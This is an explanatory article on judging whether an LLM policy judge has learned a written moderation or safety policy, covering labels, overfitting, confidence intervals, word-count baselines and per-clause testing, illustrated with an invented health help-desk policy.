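# How to tell whether an LLM judge has learned a written policy, and whether its verdicts match human judgment

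## What it means for a judge to learn a policy

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads a case, checks it against a written policy and returns a verdict, usually "violates" or "complies". The case may be a social media post, a chatbot's reply, or the record of everything an AI agent did during a task. Platforms and developers use these judges when they have more cases than people can read, and researchers who test the safety of AI agents often use them for scoring. The policies can be long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's.

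Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, write the judge as a function, v = J(π, τ), where π is the policy, τ is the case (for them, the record of an agent's actions) and v is the verdict. In *LPG* (2026), the policy is a numbered list of items, and the judge must return the numbers of the items that the content violates as well as the verdict. The item numbers are useful because a judge can reach the right verdict while citing the wrong rule.

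Take a help desk that answers health questions by chat, under a policy of three clauses:

1. A reply must not give personal dosage advice.
2. As an exception to clause 1, a reply may repeat the directions on a medicine's label.
3. If the person describes an emergency, the reply must refer them to the emergency services.

A case is one person's message and the desk's reply. A clause is any rule, exception or definition that can change a verdict, so clause 2 is a clause even though it forbids nothing. The judge must work out which clauses apply to a case and how they combine. A reply that tells a man to halve his tablets breaks clause 1. A reply that repeats the label to someone with chest pain spreading down one arm is allowed under clauses 1 and 2 but breaks clause 3, because the exception applies only to clause 1.

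### Three ways to teach a judge a policy

The most direct way to give a judge a policy is to put the text in the prompt, ahead of the case. OpenAI built two open-weight models for this purpose, and *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with older safety classifiers. People build those classifiers by collecting thousands of examples and sorting them into safe and unsafe under a policy. The classifier learns what the unsafe examples have in common but, in OpenAI's words, "never actually sees the safety policy". A gpt-oss-safeguard model receives the policy and the content together at run time, reasons about both, and returns a classification.

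A classifier for the help desk would train on thousands of labelled replies without seeing the three clauses. If most replies that mention milligrams happened to break the policy, it could do well by flagging milligrams, and it would learn the exception for labels only if the examples included enough compliant replies that fall under it. If the desk later repealed clause 2, someone would have to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier, whereas updating a judge that reads the policy would only require deleting that clause.

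Giving a judge the policy text adds flexibility but does not guarantee better verdicts. *Case as Judge* (2026) points out that small changes in a policy's wording or layout can alter decisions on the same content. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the online-safety group ROOST, recommends that a policy prompt include an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for violating and safe content, and four to six short examples from near the boundary between the two. It advises against words like "generally" and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when rules conflict. The help desk's policy, for example, would be safer with a sentence saying that clause 3 applies even where clause 2 permits the reply. The judge can return just a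 0 or 1, or the identifier of the rule with a short rationale. Based on "early testing", the guide puts the best length at 400 to 600 tokens, a token being a word or part of one. Majumdar and colleagues got their gains from much longer prompts. When they added detailed enforcement rules to Bluesky's short label definitions, other models flagged roughly half as many posts and came closer to human reviewers. The right length probably depends on the model and the policy.

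Another way to teach a judge is to show it past decisions. The simplest version puts a few labelled cases in the prompt and has the judge generalise from them. Majumdar and colleagues compared this with supplying the policy's text, on 1,000 randomly sampled Bluesky posts. They measured performance by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the judge's flags that were right with the share of real violations it caught. Their best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 with the text and 0.59 with ten typical past decisions for each type of violation. When the researchers instead picked the past decisions most similar to the post under review, the models flagged too many posts and scores fell.

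A more elaborate version uses labelled cases to rewrite the prompt. In the AI Engineer workshop *Judge the Judge* (2026), Mahmoud Mabrouk, who runs the evaluation company Agenta, used a prompt optimiser called GEPA to teach a judge an airline's customer-service rules. The optimiser runs the judge on a labelled case and compares the verdict with the label. It then passes both, with an explanation of the correct answer, to a second model that proposes a better prompt. If the judge approved a cancellation that the agent never checked for eligibility, the second model can add a rule about checking eligibility, and such rules accumulate in the prompt over many rounds.

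Mabrouk reported that accuracy on held-out cases rose from 61% to 74%. The workshop's code repository gives 65.2% to 69.6%, and nobody has established whether the two sets of figures come from the same run. More interestingly, he found that the optimiser did better when it started from a prompt without the airline's policy than from one that included it. He suspects that including the policy restricted the search. But even without the policy in the prompt, the optimiser had access to much of it through the explanations that came with the verdicts. A rulebook reconstructed from decisions in this way can differ from the one the airline wrote.

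The remaining way is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard to apply one fixed list of harms, and it is hard to get the model to apply a different one. On the random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.14 for Llama Guard under its own list and 0.24 when they gave it Bluesky's policy instead. Llama 4, the general-purpose model that Meta fine-tuned to make Llama Guard, reached 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

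Other developers fine-tune a judge to apply any policy it is given. *AdaGuard* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to train a judge to check an input against a list of policies supplied at run time. OpenAI trained its internal forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks. So even when a judge reads the policy, how it interprets that policy may depend on the labels used in its training. The skill does not always transfer. Majumdar and colleagues also tested Shieldstral, a model fine-tuned to accept different policies, and it flagged 34% of the random posts, while human reviewers found 2.7% unsafe.

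All of these methods need labelled cases, divided into three sets. The developer uses the training set to fit the weights, the prompt or the examples, and keeps the validation set out of the fitting to choose between versions of the judge. The developer uses the test set only once, after making all the choices, so that neither fitting nor choosing can have inflated the judge's score on it. Mabrouk split his 480 training cases and 112 validation cases by task, so that two runs of the same customer problem could not end up in different sets. Keeping the sets separate guards against mistaking overfitting, in which a judge picks up peculiarities of its training cases, for knowledge of the policy. The same separation is needed when the policy is pasted into the prompt, because if somebody rewords a clause after looking at the judge's mistakes, those cases become training cases.

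### Who decides what counts as correct

Each of these methods relies on a set of verdicts assumed to be correct, called the reference labels. The quality of these labels depends on who produced them.

The people who wrote the policy are one source of labels. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers, asks domain experts to write the criteria and then label 30 to 50 samples themselves, preferably with three experts and a majority vote. It warns that with a single expert, the judge inherits that person's biases. Policy authors know what they meant by a clause, but they may label by that meaning even where the text the judge receives doesn't convey it.

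Trained reviewers can label far more. In *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), four annotators with a standard rubric labelled 12,980 records without knowing which model they were checking. Only one of them saw each record, so we can't tell how often they would have agreed. Majumdar and colleagues can measure agreement because two co-authors labelled every post, with a third settling disputes. They note that none of their labels came from expert moderators.

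Crowd workers are cheaper still. The Chrome guide allows a similar approach for toxicity, with the developer collecting labels from the whole team under a shared rubric. It also calls 30 labels from an expert "infinitely better" than 300 from non-experts, though this is advice rather than a finding.

The cheapest source is another model. In *AdaGuard* the policies and the worked answers for training are synthetic, and the held-out test set comes out of the same pipeline. The explanations in Mabrouk's airline data were AI-generated as well. A judge that matches such labels may have learned the policy or may have learned the other model's habits, and there is reason to worry about the habits. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied 42 LLM judges on text in Indian languages. Where the criteria were subjective, the judges agreed with one another about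 as much as people do, yet their agreement with people reached only 58–66% of the human level. (Having a model draft the labels and an expert correct them, as the Chrome guide suggests to save time, is a compromise whose worth depends on how hard the expert looks.)

A platform's past moderation decisions can serve as labels, but they include the platform's errors. When Majumdar and colleagues reviewed posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, they judged 83.7% of them unsafe. They reached the same judgment on 34.6% of similar posts that the service had left alone. A judge that reproduced Bluesky's decisions perfectly would miss all the unsafe posts in the second group.

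Two measures follow from this. Judge accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the reference labels, whoever or whatever produced them:

judge accuracy = (cases where the verdict equals the reference label) ÷ (all cases scored)

Human-aligned accuracy replaces the reference labels with the verdicts of independent human reviewers who apply the policy to fresh cases:

human-aligned accuracy = (fresh cases where the verdict equals the reviewers' verdict) ÷ (all fresh cases scored)

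Learning a written policy and matching human judgment are the same only when independent reviewers supplied the reference labels and the cases are new to the judge. If a model wrote the labels, 95% accuracy means the judge agreed with that model on 95% of the cases.

"Human-aligned accuracy" has no settled use in the literature, and the meanings of related terms vary between works. In *MemSecBench* (2026), "judge-model accuracy" is the LLM judge's agreement with each of two people who independently labelled the same 500 records. It matched one on 453 records and the other on 459. *AgentNLQ* (2026) reports an "Accuracy (Alignment Rate)" of about 98%, but its two human judges were evaluating the LLM judge's results. Learning Commons' *Accuracy*, a documentation page for education software, separates the two measures. It uses "overall accuracy" for the match with expert labels and "expert agreement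 rate" for the share of reviewed outputs that experts accept. This distinction should be more common, because a reviewer who sees a verdict before forming an opinion may well accept it, so an acceptance rate will tend to overstate the judge's accuracy.

### Reproducing labels, applying the text, deciding as people would

Saying that a judge "knows the policy" can mean that it reproduces its labels, that it applies the policy's text, or that it decides as people would. A high score does not by itself prove all three.

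The answers differ in this invented case. A woman tells the help desk that her kidneys work poorly and asks how many of her painkillers she can take today. The desk replies with the directions on the packet: one tablet every six hours, at most four in a day. The policy's author labels this exchange "complies", because clause 2 allows a reply to repeat the label. Three nurses review it independently, and two label it "violates". In their view, quoting a general adult dose to a woman who has asked about herself and mentioned her kidneys is personal dosage advice, even if the dose comes from the packet.

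Two judges can both answer "complies" in this case for different reasons. The first applies clause 2, so its verdict changes to "violates" if the clause is deleted. The second learned in training that replies containing the words "the label says" were nearly always labeled "complies", so its verdict stays the same without the clause. Both verdicts match the reference label and differ from the judgment of most of the nurses. The two judges therefore get the same score for judge accuracy, even though only the first applies the text.

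In practice, a judge can reproduce the correct labels without applying the policy's text. *LPG* warns that models which reason freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on ideas of safety from their earlier training. In many cases those ideas give the same answer as the rule. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), a study of judges for regulatory compliance, deleted the rule from the prompt and looked for correct verdicts that became wrong. Most cases did not fit this pattern, and for those, accuracy on a labelled benchmark could not show whether a verdict had come from the rule or from the case alone. Asking the judge for its reasons is only a limited check. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) cautions that the models' written reasoning can contain language that does not reflect the policy they were asked to interpret.

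In practice, too, a judge can disagree with people because it applies the text more strictly than they do. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), LLM judges and human annotators checked whether sources supported the claims in AI-written search answers. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted. The researchers think the model held borderline claims to the strict written criterion for overstatement, while the annotator let them pass. If they are right, those 12 cases lower the judge's agreement with people but are evidence that it understands the text.

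## What training and validation accuracy can show

Tuning a judge gives its accuracy on the training and validation cases with little extra work. Together, these scores can reveal contradictory labels, a model that isn't capable enough for the task, or a judge that has memorised the training cases. They are much weaker evidence that the judge has learned the policy, because both measure agreement with the same kind of labels.

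### Low accuracy on the training cases

When a judge gets many of its own training cases wrong, the reviewers' verdicts in the training data may contradict one another. Suppose the help desk has ten nearly identical replies that quote a medicine's label, and its reviewers marked seven of them "complies" and three "violates". A judge that gives all ten the same verdict can match the reviewers on at most seven. A fine-tuned judge could match all ten by memorising the verdict for each reply, but that wouldn't help it judge a new reply of the same kind.

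To check for this, a second person can label a sample without seeing the first set of labels. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports such a check on a scheme for classifying how chatbots respond to users who disagree with them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52 between the LLM judge and an expert and 0.54 between two experts. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which studies whether models give way under argument, found a similar pattern on 30 shared items, with a kappa of 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge. Both papers trace much of the disagreement to categories that people struggled to tell apart, so a better prompt would probably not have helped much.

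The judge may also have no way to express the policy. A help-desk judge that receives only the desk's reply can't apply clause 3, because the emergency is in the person's message, and tuning can't fix that. A less obvious case appears in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), where an LLM judge decides whether evidence supports a claim. The researchers tried seven alternative prompts on 120 held-out cases. The judge got 49 of them wrong under the original prompt and all seven alternatives, and in 40 of those 49 it had rejected a claim that the evidence supported.

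A low score may also mean that the model is too weak. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) had four small models, of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, check 49 annotated exchanges against regulatory criteria. Agreement with the annotations ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%, and reordering the questions put to the judge lowered agreement by as much as 25 points. Reordering doesn't change the annotations, so that drop comes from the judge. Running a stronger model on the same cases with the same prompt quickly shows how much of a low score is due to the model.

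### High training accuracy, lower validation accuracy

A gap between training and validation accuracy usually means overfitting. Fine-tuning can store quirks of the training cases in the weights, and a prompt optimiser can write them into the prompt. For example, if all three ibuprofen cases in the help desk's training set happen to comply, the optimiser may add the sentence "replies about ibuprofen comply". That sentence is wrong, but it raises training accuracy.

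This happens more easily with smaller training sets. In *BayesPO* (2026), a prompt fitted to six examples gained an overly specific length requirement and scored 49% on the test set, while the comparison prompt scored 81%. *MAGE* (2026) used GEPA, the optimiser Mabrouk applied to the airline's rules. From 30 examples, GEPA produced prompts that scored 34.0%, while the unoptimised prompt scored 62.4%. Neither project tuned a judge, but an optimiser edits a judge's prompt in the same way.

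Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tuned a judge that scores a generated text from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it reports the facts given to the model that wrote it. They scored 540 texts by hand and repeatedly reworded the judge's prompt to bring one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, closer to those scores. They then froze the prompt, annotated another 108 texts, and ran the prompt on both sets with DeepSeek and three other models. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more than small ones, fell from 0.555 on the tuning texts to 0.350 on the new ones. The weighted kappa of Kimi K3, one of the other three models, barely changed, from 0.712 to 0.711.

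It would be easy to conclude that Kimi is less prone to overfitting, but the experiment doesn't test that. The researchers tuned the prompt on DeepSeek's answers alone, and Kimi only ran the finished version. Any gain from fitting the 540 texts would therefore show up mainly in DeepSeek's tuning score. DeepSeek also had the lowest agreement of any judge on the tuning texts, so it fitted them poorly and then did worse on new ones. (The researchers chose Kimi partly for its result on the 108 new texts, which makes those a validation set rather than a test set.)

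### How precise an accuracy score is

A drop between two sets can also be luck. If a judge gets 90 of 100 validation cases right, its accuracy over all the cases it might meet is probably near 90%, and a confidence interval says how near. The Wilson interval suits accuracy scores because it never runs past 0% or 100% and behaves well with few cases. With p for the observed accuracy, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two limits are:

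[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 90 correct out of 100, the numerator is 0.919 ± 0.062 and the denominator is 1.038, so the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. A validation score of 90% on 100 cases therefore can't distinguish a judge that is right 83% of the time from one that is right 94% of the time. Nine correct out of ten gives 60% to 98%, while 900 out of 1,000 gives 88% to 92%. The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. It assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble the ones the judge will evaluate, and that the labels are correct.

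DeepSeek's score matched the human score exactly on 54.8% of the tuning texts and 48.1% of the new ones. That drop could be chance, because with 108 new texts the formula gives an interval of 39% to 57% around the second figure. The evidence for overfitting is therefore the much larger fall in weighted kappa, which Kochelka and colleagues report without an interval.

Chance affects scores more on smaller sets. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, tuned a judge for an assistant used at AstraZeneca. Five experts graded 30 answers, of which 20 supplied examples for the judge's prompt and 10 were used to evaluate it. The alignment score is 1 when the judge's grade equals the experts' majority grade, 0.5 when it is one step away and 0 when it is two steps away, averaged over four criteria. It rose from 0.800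 to 0.862. Ten answers graded on four criteria give 40 grades, so the improvement is equivalent to a net five grades moving one step closer to the experts.

Those ten answers weren't a fully independent test either, because the researchers had already used all 30 to choose Gemini 3.1 Pro over three other models. The experts' majority votes contained no failures on relevancy or structural clarity, two of the four criteria, so agreement there is little evidence of whether the judge would notice one. Granqvist and colleagues explain that the experts' time limited the size of the set. A set that small can still reveal a judge's habits, such as the strictness about completeness that they found, but it can't establish a six-point gain.

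### Choosing the best of many prompts

Tuning usually means comparing several versions and keeping the winner, which biases the winner's score even if no prompt has memorised anything. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 85% and each making its errors independently of the others. On 100 validation cases, chance spreads their scores around 85% with a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 100), or about 3.6 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt should score about 85 + 1.87 × 3.6, or roughly 92%. (The exact binomial figure is 91.3%.)

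All 20 prompts are equally good, so the developer gains nothing by choosing among them, yet the winning score is six or seven points too high. The same prompt would average 85% on fresh test sets. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it arises even when nobody trains any weights, because picking the prompt with the best score favours prompts that happened to do well on the particular cases tested. This is why developers must not use the test set to choose a prompt.

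Real prompts for the same policy tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller than in this calculation, but it doesn't disappear. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect by choosing the best of several prompt rewrites on sets of 8 to 256 items, then scoring it on items not used in the selection. The chosen rewrite's true advantage was smaller than the one measured during selection, by about as much as a model of sampling noise predicted.

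In other experiments with prompt optimisers, the gains carried over to new cases but were smaller there. Across 17 edited prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 on test cases. Some of that gap is overfitting, since the optimiser also took feedback from the validation cases. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose a prompt on 24 tasks and tested it on 500 others that shared no topic with them. On the 500 tasks, the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the original 24. The researchers attribute the difference to choosing the prompt on a small set with a noisy judge.

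Accuracy on a small set of cases can miss a real difference as well as show a false one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, two prompts each got 16 of 24 development cases right, but their accuracy differed by more than eight percentage points on the 120 held-out cases.

### The balance of examples in the prompt

The mix of verdicts among the labelled examples in a prompt can shift the judge's own verdicts. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this on a Llama judge that accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos by comparing them with a reference answer. They changed only the four examples in the prompt. For comparison, two human annotators judged 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another model broke ties. The consensus was to accept 56.5% of the answers in the first dataset and 63.5% in the second.

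With two accepted and two rejected examples, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate. With three accepted and one rejected, it rose to 86.0% and 83.0%, which is 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human rate. With one accepted and three rejected, it moved by at most 1.5 points. The researchers suggest that the model already tends to accept, so accepted examples strengthen that tendency while rejected ones only offset it. This is their interpretation, as they didn't record the probabilities that would confirm it.

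Accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The error counts that Ahmad and colleagues give for the first dataset imply that the judge matched the human verdict on 127 of 200 answers with mostly accepted examples, and on 118 and 131 with the two balanced sets. But with mostly accepted examples it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7, whereas the balanced sets produced the two errors in nearly equal numbers. In a policy judge, wrongly accepted cases are missed violations, so counting the two kinds of error separately is useful.

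This evidence is limited because each skew was tested with only one set of examples, the set with mostly accepted examples also had a different mix of question types, and the judge was given reference answers rather than a policy. Still, a developer who illustrates a policy with four good replies and no bad ones is taking a risk that is easy to avoid by including some bad ones.

The score also depends on which examples are in the prompt. With one example, five random draws gave scores between 53.1% and 71.2% on the first dataset, although the model that wrote the answers also received the example. With the first draw, the score was 16.1 points higher than without an example, but the average gain over all five draws was 5.9 points, which could be due to chance.

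### Splits by case, by clause and by date

*TextReg* (2026) warns that an optimised prompt can do well on held-out cases from the same source and still fail on related but different ones. The meaning of a validation score therefore depends on how the developer divided the cases.

Splitting the data by case tests whether the judge can handle new cases under the policy it was tuned on. Related cases have to stay on the same side of the split, as they did when Mabrouk split the airline data by task. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) pairs records of an agent's actions with policies, and puts each record wholly in training or wholly in testing. Otherwise a judge could be tested on a record it had already been trained on under a different policy.

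*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) uses two test sets, neither of which shares a scenario with the training data. One has 1,070 episodes from scenario groups that also appear in the training data, and the other has 304 episodes from groups that don't. A judge that does well on both can handle unfamiliar situations. But both sets use the same policy families as the training data, so neither score shows how the judge would handle a new kind of rule.

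To test whether a judge can apply a clause it wasn't trained on, the developer needs to hold out every case to which that clause applies and give the judge the clause only at test time. The help desk could tune a judge on dosage and labels, then add clause 3 and test the judge on emergencies. The test is fair only if the judge takes the policy as input. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image moderation, does something similar with whole policies. One of its splits uses families of policy that appear in training, and the other uses policy definitions held out from training.

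Splitting cases by date, with older ones for tuning and newer ones for testing, comes closest to the conditions the judge will face in deployment. People will ask the help desk about medicines that weren't on sale when the developer tuned the judge, and the chatbot that writes the replies may change too. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) includes a small check of this kind. After validating their judge, the researchers replaced Sonnet 5, one of the models under study, with the newly released Sonnet 5.5, so they tested the judge again on 21 replies from the new model. The retest was sensible, but even 21 correct out of 21 would give an interval reaching down to 85%. If a judge scores lower on newer cases, the developer still has to find out whether the cases changed or the reviewers' standard did.

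### High accuracy on both, and the word-count baseline

If training and validation accuracy are both 95%, and a proper test set confirms it, the judge has learned regularities that hold across the labelled cases. These may be the policy itself or features that happen to correlate with the labels. One easy way to find out how accurate a judge could be using only such features is to train a model that can't understand the policy.

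The word-count baseline is such a model. It counts how often each word appears in a case, ignoring the order, and gives more weight to words that appear in few cases, a scheme called TF-IDF. A simple classifier then learns which words go with which verdict, without seeing the policy. On the help desk's cases, it might learn that "milligrams" counts towards a violation and "packet" counts against one. If the baseline reached 93% accuracy and the LLM judge reached 95%, the judge's score would be poor evidence that it had learned the three clauses.

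Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, ran this baseline on seven public benchmarks for judging compliance with rules. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen violation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen compliant case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They compared the baseline with their own detector, a probe that uses a language model's internal activations. For the random probe in the table, they applied the same tuning procedure to randomly chosen directions.

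| Benchmark | Word-count model | Probe | Random probe | Verdict on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | 0.714 | degenerate |
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | 0.576 | degenerate |
| SafePyramid | 0.90 or more | 0.871 | 0.673 | degenerate |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.708 | degenerate |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | 0.549 | borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | 0.603 | clean |
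| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | 0.530 | clean |

A benchmark is "degenerate" if the word-count model scores high on it and the probe doesn't clearly beat that model. Four of the seven benchmarks are degenerate, so a good score on them can't show that a detector applies rules. OmniCompliance is the most borderline of the four, because the probe has the higher average there. But when the researchers compared the probe with the strongest of several crude baselines in each of the benchmark's 20 regulatory domains, the probe was clearly better in only 11, one short of the target they had set in advance. The random probe's score of 0.714 on the same benchmark is another example of the winner's curse. A detector with no knowledge of compliance scores well above 0.5 if its best setting is selected during tuning.

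The wording of the cases reveals their labels because of how people build these benchmarks. OmniCompliance draws on accounts of enforcement, and each case originally included a line stating the outcome, such as a fine. Sadhu and colleagues removed that line, but their probe's score dropped only from 0.968 to 0.952 because the rest of the account still sounded like a violation. A sentiment detector fitted to film reviews averaged 0.914 on the same cases. Even on AIReg-Bench, which human experts labelled, a classifier based on word counts scored 0.957. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response followed its instructions, the word-count classifier scored only 0.574.

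Two of the results need qualifying. On SafePyramid, the word-count model read only the rule. Word counts from the conversation alone scored 0.500, so the shortcut there is to guess the verdict from the rule alone. On DynaBench, the 0.982 comes from fitting and scoring the model on different parts of the test set. When the researchers fitted it on the benchmark's published training set instead, it scored close to chance on the test set. A judge tuned on that training set would therefore not have learned this shortcut. The audit shows whether word patterns could produce a high score on a benchmark, but not whether a given judge relies on them.

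Testing a judge on clauses that were absent from training can catch one that has memorised particular clauses, but passing the test doesn't show that the judge uses the clauses it is given. Sadhu and colleagues tried such a split on their probe. In their original split of OmniCompliance, 68% of the test cases shared a rule with the training cases. When they kept only the test cases whose rules had not appeared in training, the probe's AUROC was 0.962, compared with 0.956 on the full test set. (One of the 19 domains they could check, on fundamental rights, fell from 0.909 to 0.731, but it had only 31 cases left.) The probe also did just as well when they deleted the rule from the text altogether, and a detector that ignores the rules would not do worse because the rules are new.

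## Testing each clause, alone and within the whole policy

An overall accuracy score mixes cases from every clause, so a judge can get one clause almost entirely wrong and still score well if few cases depend on it. A clause test avoids this by scoring each clause separately on its own cases.

### Writing cases for each clause

The developer starts by listing the clauses, including exceptions and definitions. A judge that applies a rule but forgets its exception will flag replies that the policy allows. For each clause, someone then writes clear violations, clear non-violations, and pairs of cases near the boundary. The two cases in a pair are nearly identical, but one detail changes the correct verdict. The help desk's list could begin like this:

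| Clause | Clear violation | Clear non-violation | Near-boundary pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No personal dosage advice | "Halve your tablets tonight." | The reply explains what a milligram is. | "At your weight, half a tablet is enough" violates. "Ask a pharmacist whether half a tablet is enough" complies. |
| 2. Exception for labels | "The label says two, but three is fine for you." | The reply repeats the directions on the packet. | "The label says one every six hours" complies. Adding "so take your next one at nine" violates. |
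| 3. Emergencies | Someone has chest pain now, and the reply only repeats the label. | Someone has chest pain now, and the reply refers them to the emergency services. | The reply repeats the label and nothing else. It violates if the chest pain is happening now and complies if it happened last year. |

For clause 2, the violations are replies that look as if the exception covers them but fall outside it.

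Each case should depend on only one clause. A reply that tells someone with chest pain to double his tablets breaks clauses 1 and 3, so a judge can flag it correctly without detecting the emergency. A case that tests clause 3 therefore needs a reply that complies with clause 1. It also helps to give credit for a pair only when both verdicts are right. A judge that flags everything gets half the cases right but none of the pairs, and a judge that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average.

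Some cases should test how clauses combine, such as a reply that repeats the label to someone in an emergency. Combining clauses is hard for models. *COMPACT* (Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) tested leading models on contract questions that require reasoning across several clauses and found accuracies of 34% to 57%. Training on the ACE dataset raised accuracy on compliance tasks by 22 to 43 points. A policy of three clauses has only three pairs to test, but one of 57 rules has 1,596, so the developer of a long policy has to concentrate on rules that override or limit each other.

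This work is still needed when the developer samples real traffic, because rare clauses may hardly come up there. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) ran judges on 500 conversations under 57 rules. They found no significant effect for the rule against sexual content involving minors, and attributed this to having almost no conversations that tested it. The developer can also generate cases from the policy, as Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) do for safety tests in *Inverting the Shield*. If a model generates the cases, the policy's author should check the labels, since a model that misreads a clause will probably write cases that fit the misreading.

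### Reporting errors by clause

Suppose the help desk tests its judge on 200 cases, sorted by the clause that decides them. The intervals in the table are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Clause | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dosage advice | 150 | 147 | 98% | 94% to 99% |
| 2. Exception for labels | 40 | 34 | 85% | 71% to 93% |
| 3. Emergencies | 10 | 4 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
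| All | 200 | 185 | 92.5% | 88% to 95% |

The judge scores 92.5% overall and 40% on emergencies. The overall figure is high because three quarters of the cases concern clause 1. With equal numbers of cases per clause and the same accuracy on each, it would be about 74%. The 92.5% figure describes the judge's performance only on this mix of cases, and is a poor guide to its accuracy on the emergency clause, where mistakes could be most dangerous.

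Even a score of 40% may overstate how well the judge has learned clause 3. Suppose six of the ten replies break the clause and four comply. A judge that ignored the clause and answered "complies" every time would also get 4 out of 10 right. The developer therefore needs to count missed violations and false alarms separately for each clause.

High overall accuracy can hide poor detection of non-compliant clauses. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks non-disclosure agreements against an organisation's policies, reports an example. Across five contracts, a method it calls legal reasoning had its highest accuracy, 78.8%, on the fourth, but its F1 for non-compliant clauses on that contract was 24.7%, its lowest of the five.

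Ten cases are also too few. Wide as it is, the interval of 17% to 69% is enough to show that something is wrong with clause 3, but a good result on ten cases would prove little. If a judge has a true miss rate of q, the probability that it misses none of n independent violations is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

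With no misses in 10 violations, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%. With none in 30 it could be about 9.5%, or nearly one emergency in ten. The developer would need 59 violations without a miss to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. So the number of cases for a clause should depend on how much a miss would cost, not on how often the clause comes up. (The formula counts violations only, so compliant cases about emergencies don't add to n.)

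### Getting every policy right at once

Platforms often check a post against several policies, such as one on hate speech and another on fraud. Exact-match scoring counts a case as correct only if the judge reaches the right verdict under all of them. If the judge is right with probability p under each of k policies, and its errors under one are independent of its errors under the others, then:

exact match = pᵏ

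If a judge is 98% accurate on each of ten policies and its errors are independent, it gets all ten verdicts right on about 82% of posts (0.98¹⁰). Real errors may cluster in difficult posts, however. The exact-match rate would be 98% if all the errors fell on the same posts, and 80% if no two fell on the same post.

OpenAI used exact matching in an internal evaluation of gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. Each model received several policies at once and had to match the reference labels for every one. OpenAI also reported F1 on two public datasets: its own 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat, which consists of users' messages to a chatbot.

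| Model | Exact match across policies | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

With an exact-match score of 46.3%, gpt-oss-safeguard could still be getting most of its individual verdicts right. Ten independent policies at 92.6% accuracy each would produce that score, and so would five at 85.7%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so nobody can calculate the accuracy on each one from its exact-match scores.

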